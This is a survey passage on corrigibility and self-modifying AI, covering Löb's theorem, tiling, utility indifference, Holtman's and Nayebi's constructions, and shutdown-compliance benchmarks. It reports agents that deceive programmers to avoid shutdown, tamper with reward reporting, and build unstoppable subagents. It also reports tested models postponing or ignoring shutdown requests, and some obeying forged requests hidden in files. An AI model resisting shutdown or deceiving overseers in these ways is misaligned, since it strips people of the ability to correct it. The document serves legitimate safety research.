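Löb's theorem applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, and some researchers have tried to drop one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that do not always know whether they know something. This removes line 4 of the proof above, so Löb's theorem no longer follows, though the agents' beliefs must still be consistent and well supported. But a gate that checks formal proofs can't drop line 4, because any proof system strong enough to reason about software in the usual way can also verify its own proofs.

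Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that estimates quantities from arguments that may later turn out to be wrong. If the procedure found an argument that there is a good argument for some conclusion, it could plausibly revise its estimate without having the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, because the estimate is always open to revision.

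Logical induction is the best-developed version of this idea. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it indefinitely. It also comes to treat its later probabilities as reliable. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives the statement at least about 90%. This property holds only in the limit, after an unspecified amount of computation, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next update.

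Trusting a successor's beliefs also differs from approving its actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post, tried to derive the second from the first. It assumes that the agent trusts its future beliefs even when it supposes that a particular event has happened. The post calls this assumption "emphatically false in general", but its author thought it plausible, though not certain, that logical inductors satisfy a special condition that would make the assumption usable.

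### Later work on tiling

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) revisited the problem for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, but such an agent can still have other reasons to rewrite itself. Suppose it would gain from being trusted to keep a promise, but will gain more by breaking the promise when the time comes. If it decides afresh at each moment, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that keeps promises.

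Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Such an agent keeps the promise without having to rewrite itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their work, gives the main result as

$$E(u\mid\pi(o)=a_m)\;\le\;\max_{a}E(u\mid\pi(o)=a)$$

Here $u$ is utility, $\pi(o)$ is what the agent does after observation $o$, $a_m$ is any self-modifying action, and $a$ ranges over ordinary actions. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

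The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every consequence of what it knows. This is awkward for a theory of Vingean reflection, because an omniscient agent could calculate what its successor would do. The follow-up replaces omniscience with learning. It shows that the agent's errors add up to a fixed allowance on the right-hand side instead of multiplying, and that under further assumptions their average shrinks towards zero. Even then, the agent could occasionally make a bad modification, which may be tolerable for ordinary performance but not for a safety constraint.

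### Would the system want to keep its goals?

A system that could prove its successor safe might still have no reason to build a safe one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent able to rewrite its utility function at any time may or may not preserve it, depending on how the agent values the future.

Let $u_1$ be the original utility function, $u_{k+1}$ the one that the agent installs at step $k$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened up to then. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later steps less weight, the three definitions are

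$$V_{\text{hedonistic}}=E_{\text{current}}\Bigl[\sum_k\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Bigr]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}}=E_{\text{current}}\Bigl[\sum_k\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k)\Bigr]\qquad V_{\text{realistic}}=E_{\text{installed}}\Bigl[\sum_k\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k)\Bigr]$$

The label on $E$ shows which policy the agent expects to follow in the future. "Current" means the policy it has now, and "installed" means whatever policy it will have when it acts. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account how a rewrite would affect its later actions.

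Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1, the agent wins half its games, and $\gamma=0.9$. Its present value is then $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. After the change, its moves would no longer affect its utility, so suppose it would win one game in a hundred.

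| Agent | Value if it keeps its function | Value if it changes it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.1 | keeps it |

Each result has a general proof. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always optimal, and in the worst case the agent then cares only about surviving to receive its reward. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's original policy is optimal, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. Installing a worse policy would lower the value of the present action, so an optimal agent would not choose that action.

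This last guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. A new policy might behave badly in situations that the agent's own choices should never lead to, which could matter if a fault or an outsider causes one. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports who won. The agent may even switch off useful behaviour, such as exploring or learning better goals, if that behaviour lowers its expected utility.

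A realistic agent has a reason to preserve a safety constraint only if $u_1$ includes it. An agent that reliably preserves its goals will also preserve any mistakes in them, and may resist people who try to correct those mistakes (see the next section).

### Small errors that grow

The theorem on realistic agents requires perfect optimisation, but real systems make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee no longer holds for agents with limited rationality. It considers agents that sometimes choose an action slightly worse than the best one, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. The harm from the last three flaws does not grow over time. But if an agent sometimes chooses worse actions, its performance can deteriorate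 exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them.

Discounting helps to explain how a tiny error can do so much damage. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. A modification that makes the agent worthless from 66 steps ahead onwards costs at most

$$\frac{0.9^{66}}{1-0.9}\approx0.0096$$

by the agent's present reckoning. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could install this modification without noticing anything wrong. If the agent could not rewrite itself, it would still choose about as well at step 66 as it does today.

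Everitt and colleagues give a reason to expect a very capable agent to protect its goals, but the result on limited agents suggests that systems that are not yet that capable may not. Current systems are clearly not yet that capable. An agent's preference for keeping its constraints is therefore a poor substitute for a gate, even if the constraints are part of its goals.

### When an outside checker approves each successor

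If a separate gate approves every successor, the Löbian obstacle largely goes away. Suppose each version of the system uses $T_0$, and the gate uses $T_1$, which includes the assumption that $T_0$ is sound. The gate can prove that a successor that acts only on $T_0$ proofs will keep its log on. It can check each later candidate with the same $T_1$. Neither theory has to get weaker from one version to the next, so the series can continue indefinitely.

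In the operating system Fallenstein and Kumar describe, each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a simple comparison of the code confirms that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, has not changed. People have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its conclusions are true. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a similar restriction on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In a reply to Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), one researcher prefers to assume a "fixed meta level" because this would make useful properties easier to prove, while the rest of the AI could still become very powerful.

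One reason to take the obstacle seriously is that gates need changes too. Lean's developers had to repair faults in the proof checker, and a gate that never improves may eventually be too slow or too limited for the candidates it receives. If the system may propose a new gate, someone has to decide whether the candidates that gate accepts will be safe. Fallenstein and Kumar needed their nested cardinals for this case, in which an update can alter the replacement mechanism.

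A system can make some changes to its proof checker without requiring any extra trust. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can replace its entire checker if it receives a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything new. This kind of replacement would be enough for many upgrades, though not for one that adds a stronger axiom.

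*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) allows changes to the gate by stacking gates in levels. It demonstrates this with a programming language that can alter its own rules if Lean verifies a proof that existing programs will keep their results. The gate accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, because this expression previously had no meaning and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejected a change that would double every numerical result. The system can modify each gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up. However many levels the designer adds, something at the top has to be trusted, and here that includes Lean's kernel.

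People can approve changes to the top gate, but if a more capable system wrote the change, they face a version of the Vingean problem themselves. Abram Demski's more recent work addresses this problem, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

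Researchers also disagree about how much a problem with formal proofs matters for systems that learn from data. According to an internal review that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI expects whatever obstructs proof to obstruct practical reasoners too, although a response in the same document says this summary doesn't quite capture MIRI's view. So far, the failures in self-improving systems have had simpler causes, such as the DGM's unprotected markers. For systems like this, keeping the gate fixed and letting people approve its repairs is a reasonable answer to the obstacle, but it becomes less satisfactory as the repairs become too complex for people to check.

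## Can a specification require a system to accept correction, and to build successors that do?

A system that protects its present goals may refuse a repair that people have approved. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced this idea to the field in *Corrigibility* (2015) and tried to write a utility function that would produce this behaviour.

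They studied shutdown because it is the simplest kind of correction. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five desiderata for the utility function:

1. It must give the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent a reason to prevent this.
3. It must not give the agent a reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It must give the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only to the extent that these obey shutdown commands too.
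5. In all other respects, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

The fourth requirement matters most for self-improvement. Without it, a system could obey every shutdown command and still build successors that ignore them. Their broader definition of corrigibility also requires an agent that modifies itself to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it.

Soares and colleagues argue against trying to get all this by adding penalties for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and for building agents without one. They say a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception does not cover. They consider an agent that looks for such ways dangerous even if it finds none, and would rather remove its motive for looking.

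### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$. If deceiving its programmers lowers the value of its normal work to 9 but reduces the chance of a press to 10%, it expects $0.9\times9+0.1\times2=8.3$, so it deceives them.

Making shutdown more valuable creates the opposite problem, because the agent then has a reason to get itself shut down. If a shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone. If it gives up 1 to behave alarmingly and so raises the chance of a press to 90%, it can expect 18.9.

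Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, makes the two outcomes equally valuable. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutdown. After a press, the agent gets $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

If shutdown is worth 2, the correction for an honest agent is $10-2=8$, so it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it deceives its programmers, the correction is $9-2=7$, so it gets 9 either way. The agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, so it has no reason to give up 1 by deceiving them.

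This removes the motive to resist, but the agent also stops caring whether shutdown works. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop function would save a little time:

| | With a stop function | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
| Value of the shutdown if someone does | 2 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 8 | 1,010.01 |
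| Value after correction, in either case | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction grows to cover the whole loss of 1,002, so the agent leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain is or how bad the failed shutdown is. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites itself, which makes utility indifference a poor basis for a self-improving system.

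The correction can also give the agent a reason to cause the button to be pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of normal work, given no press, is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm.

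Soares and colleagues left the problem open. They also noticed a tension between the last two desiderata, because an agent has to give up some of its normal work to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and nobody has specified how much. If it had to put preserving that behaviour above everything else, it might use most of its resources to check repeatedly that the button still works.

### Holtman's construction

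In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first version 2019), Holtman changes how the agent calculates the correction and claims to meet all five desiderata. His simulated agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to its utility and each electric car adds 1, but after people press a button to end petrol production, each petrol car subtracts 2. In each step, the agent can either build ten cars or build nine and lobby to delay the button press. Without a correction, it lobbies, and with enough influence it prevents the button press altogether.

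Holtman calculates the correction from the state $x$ in which someone has just pressed the button:

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x)$$

$V_N$ is what an agent with the normal reward function could earn from that point, and $V_S$ is what an agent with an intact shutdown function could earn. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any level of influence in the published comparison. The coin trick also fails, because neither term includes losses incurred by the time of the press.

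Basing the correction on what the intact shutdown function would earn protects that function from self-modification. Suppose that after a press, normal work would earn 150 and the intact shutdown function would earn 100, so the correction is 50 and the total is 150. If the agent had weakened its shutdown function and so earned only 60 by the original standard, the correction would still be 50 and the total would be 110. The agent would lose 40 by weakening the function, whereas in the earlier design the correction would have risen by 40 to offset the loss.

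The correction does not deter the agent from building separate machines that cannot be stopped. An unstoppable second production line lowers what the agent could earn by following even an intact shutdown function, so $V_S$ falls, and the correction rises and cancels the loss. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 in any state from which an agent following the shutdown function could not earn at least 5. In the simulation, where stoppable and unstoppable lines cost the same to build, the agent was indifferent between them without the penalty and built the stoppable one with it.

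Holtman acknowledges a gap in this protection. A subagent that makes only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. For such cases, he expects that an advanced agent will have an incentive to keep control of its subagents, since it may need to give them new tasks later. His claim to meet the fourth desideratum therefore rests partly on this assumption.

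The second and third desiderata depend partly on the hardware. The agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised production by even 1% in that step, so designers have to ensure that both actions reduce production.

The proof also depends on the agent being able to protect its reward function. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra cars to delete its correction, and the agent accepts an offer of six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the offer needed to about 5,000 cars, but it also makes threats against that function more effective.

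The correction also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent is using. Otherwise the agent can gain by building a device that would sabotage production if it detected the pure shutdown function. The device lowers $V_S$ in the calculation, which raises the correction, even if it never acts. Holtman's revised correction does not need this assumption. A later analysis of his, cited in the revised paper, found that an agent can satisfy every desideratum and still lobby for other reasons.

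### When the system is wrong about what people want

A different approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want, so it treats an order to shut down as evidence that its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent has a reason to obey even without a special shutdown rule.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a system's reason to accept correction. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a framework in which a system learns a person's goals while working for that person. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system believe that the risky plan is worth $2+52\theta$.

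The faulty system expects at least 2 from the risky plan whatever $\theta$ is, so an order can change its belief about $\theta$ but not its choice. If $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected result by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the system at all. Adding a shutdown command that the system is free to ignore does not help.

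Designing the system to obey the command helps. The person can order the safe plan and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid situations where the button works, it will. Carey's simple version of utility indifference prevented this when avoiding them left the system slightly worse off, but failed when the system could gain slightly by reusing the button's hardware for something else.

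Carey claims only that the argument for obedience depends on the system having the right model of human preferences, not that uncertainty is useless. An emergency stop is most necessary when that model is wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module with verified code that works despite mistakes elsewhere in the system, and he recommends giving the system some incentive to keep it. In a self-improving system, a gate can check that an update has left a small module unchanged far more easily than it can check everything the system believes about people.

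### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides the utility function into five components instead of trying to balance two. In each round, an assistant can act at once, which disables the off switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It scores as follows:

1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves.
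2. **Switch access:** 0 if its move leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and less if the chance changes.
3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** 0 if it leaves its ability to achieve a range of other goals unchanged, and as little as −1 if not. This is a version of the attainable-utility measure described earlier.
5. **Task reward:** anything from $-B$ to $B$.

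The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$. The weights fall from first to last, and the gaps between them have to be large enough:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{s}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $s$ is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If $B=1$ and $s=0.5$, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. An assistant that acts without approval then scores at most $-10+6+1=-3$, even if it tells the truth, has no impact and gets the full task reward. One that waits scores at least $10-6-5-1=-2$, even if everything else goes wrong, so waiting always scores higher.

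Similar comparisons cover lying and avoidable impact. Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells only the truth, has the least possible impact, and pursues the task within those limits. The theorem does not cover successors because they have no time to act in one round.

The theorem does not rule out manipulation by selective truth. If several true messages have equally low impact, the assistant picks the one that leads to the highest expected task reward. When that reward is wrong, the assistant may pick a true but one-sided account that persuades the person to approve a harmful action.

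### Learned goals and later rounds

In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate these components. Theorem 2 bounds the chance that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has avoidable impact:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

The margins $\Delta_i$ measure by how much the weights satisfy each of the three conditions. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned score, and the control error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. The weights above give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5. With a model error of 0.005 and a control error of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 9.6%.

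Both errors are harder to keep small than they appear. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual cases, which an improvement loop tends to find. The theorem also measures the control error by the true score, so it assumes the policy is already close to optimal by the standard developers are trying to estimate.

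Theorem 3 extends the result to an assistant that works for $T$ rounds and can create others. Nayebi defines the action that creates a subagent so that the subagent inherits all five components, which means the requirement on successors holds by construction. The assistant must still wait for approval before creating anything. The theorem does not cover a successor that someone builds in another way, so a gate would have to enforce the inheritance.

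The bound weakens quickly over time. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it contains the factor

$$1+\frac1\gamma+\frac1{\gamma^2}+\dots+\frac1{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

Nayebi notes that if $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, developers cannot meet the theorem's conditions with larger weights alone and must also limit the rewards. When $\gamma$ is just below 1/2, the factor is above 1,000 for ten rounds and above a million for twenty, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Discounting this heavily also makes a reward ten rounds away worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

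Theorem 3 also covers gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if none of the listed failures occurs, the bound on the chance that this loss passes 0.9 within ten rounds is about 96%. Nayebi describes the framework as implementable, and the priority order is a useful design, but these guarantees are too weak to certify a long-running agent.

### What a time limit can certify

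Someone might also tamper with the five components, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This is another limit that follows from the halting problem, and it applies even if the checker can consult the results of an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

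With a limit of $H$ steps, the question becomes decidable. Nayebi proves that a randomised check can then answer it in time polynomial in the size of the agent and its environment. The developer can prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. This could let a regulator check a proprietary system, but the result covers only those $H$ steps.

### Which shutdown requests must the system obey?

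In Elliott Thornley's shorter formulation of the shutdown problem, the agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that this is hard to achieve for agents whose preferences meet six conditions. Most are standard, such as transitivity (if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, it prefers $X$ to $Z$). The most contentious is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only for the effects of doing so. Such an agent will prevent a press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and cause a press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

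Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this does not show that a dangerous AI would resist shutdown. He restricts the requirement to stated circumstances $C$. The agent must shut down when asked in $C$, must not try to prevent such requests in $C$, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, $C$ covers situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since it might be good for an agent about to cause a catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown.

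His main objection is that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. An agent may likewise stop because the request persuades it that continuing would be harmful, or because it cares about respecting the request. An agent that cares about respecting the request violates Thornley's condition that it be indifferent to interfering with the button.

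Carey's sign error shows how the first of these replies can fail, because a system with the wrong values may not regard the harm as bad. Thorstad accepts that an agent might be indifferent to human preferences, but argues that imperfect alignment does not imply such indifference, which needs its own evidence. His paper weakens the case that shutdown resistance is likely in a catastrophe, but does not provide a way to rule out shutdown resistance in a particular candidate.

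For a gate, restricting the requirement to $C$ makes it easier to meet but harder to check. If the system decides whether its actions would be catastrophic, it can refuse any request it considers mistaken. A rule to stop for every authorised request would sometimes interrupt useful work, but a tester can check compliance in ordinary tasks. A self-improving system also needs the requirement on successors, which neither Thornley's formulation nor Thorstad's includes.

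*The Veto Variable* (2026) compares two further ways to make agents easier to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. According to Thorstad, agents trained this way in small grid worlds learned to choose almost randomly between lengths and still collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

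Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up any benefit, however large, that takes longer to achieve. In his example, an ordinary agent presses a button that adds three steps to its life, and collects two coins, while the trained agent often settles for one. Some of this loss is intended, because the training should remove an agent's motive to extend its life whenever it can earn more by doing so.

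### Turning the desiderata into checks

A gate can test each of the original desiderata, but the tests provide different amounts of assurance:

| Desideratum | Check on a candidate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down on request | Prove that the code that stops the system still works, and interrupt the candidate during many tasks | The proof covers only the processes that this code controls |
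| Do not prevent a press | Give the candidate cheap ways to disable the button or delay its use | It may wait for a better opportunity |
| Do not cause a press | Create situations in which a shutdown would benefit the candidate | Testers may miss the situation that matters |
| Build only successors that obey | Give every new process the same stop control, then stop the parent and check its descendants | The system may start a process elsewhere |
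| Otherwise work normally | Compare task scores with and without the shutdown rules | Someone must decide how large a loss to accept |

The shutdown path is the easiest part to prove because it need not involve the model. Soni used a model checker to show that in his simplified runtime no agent acts after a supervisor stops it. Holtman suggests a stop button that lets the system continue only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key, so people stop it by no longer sending them. A gate can require every candidate to keep this mechanism unchanged.

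Testing is needed to find out whether the model cooperates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into a recorded task and see how an agent responds. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task.

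The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. One, Kimi K3, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the agent issued its next command without openly refusing.

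Each model faced 3,000 tests per collection. If these were independent, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. But they reuse 50 tasks and six wordings, so the evidence is weaker. The result also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5 failed 0.0% of tests on Terminal-Bench with the signature check, but 23.0% in a smaller test without it. A gate would have to repeat the test after a change to the harness, even if the model stayed the same.

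Failures like these do not prove a desire to survive. Thorstad discusses an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three models kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs after being warned that the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions on how to allow the shutdown eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. A gate should reject a candidate that does not stop, whatever the reason, but the reason affects how developers repair it.

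A motive to manipulate is much harder to rule out. A candidate may comply because it accepts correction or because resistance would not currently work, and the two can look identical in every test. Soares and colleagues warn that a system could behave as its programmers wish only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Reading the code is not enough to rule out such a motive either. Utility indifference fits on one line, but it took careful analysis to discover that it rewards an agent for building an arm to press its own button. The code around a language model is even less informative, because the model's inclinations depend on its weights. Holtman and Nayebi can prove things about motives only because they assume an agent that maximises a utility function they have written down.

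Successors need their own test. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how people could lose control of systems with many agents, argues that limited tests of individual agents do not show that a whole system can be corrected. It calls for tests in which agents that people can shut down create successors. A gate could let a candidate create several generations of successors, stop the first generation and check that the rest stop too. Outside the test, the ledger that Zhu and Wang propose would block protected actions by any version with a revoked ancestor. This would limit what a successor can do even if its parent had no motive to pass on the shutdown mechanism.

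### Obedience to the wrong people

Corrigibility makes a system safer only if the people who correct it use that power well. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible assistant asks for permission, receives it and takes the more harmful option. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit in the one-round game requires an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever that is the better choice.

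*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It describes as unsolved the problem of building an agent that defers to legitimate authority and still resists misuse. Biyani and colleagues found a version of this problem when they hid shutdown requests in files that agents read during their work. Without a way to check signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorised requests and Qwen obeyed none, although Qwen had been by far the worst at obeying genuine ones. Signatures help, but they prove only that the signer had the key, and a thief or a corrupt operator could have it too.

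Even legitimate authorities may disagree. Holtman points out that a system's owner may profit from behaviour that the rest of society wants to stop, and that emergency services might need to stop the system without asking the owner. A specification can reduce the danger by letting more people stop a system than change its goals. An attacker who can only stop the system can still cause damage, for instance by halting machinery that people depend on, but cannot give it new goals. Changing its goals needs the stricter approval rules that apply to amending the specification.
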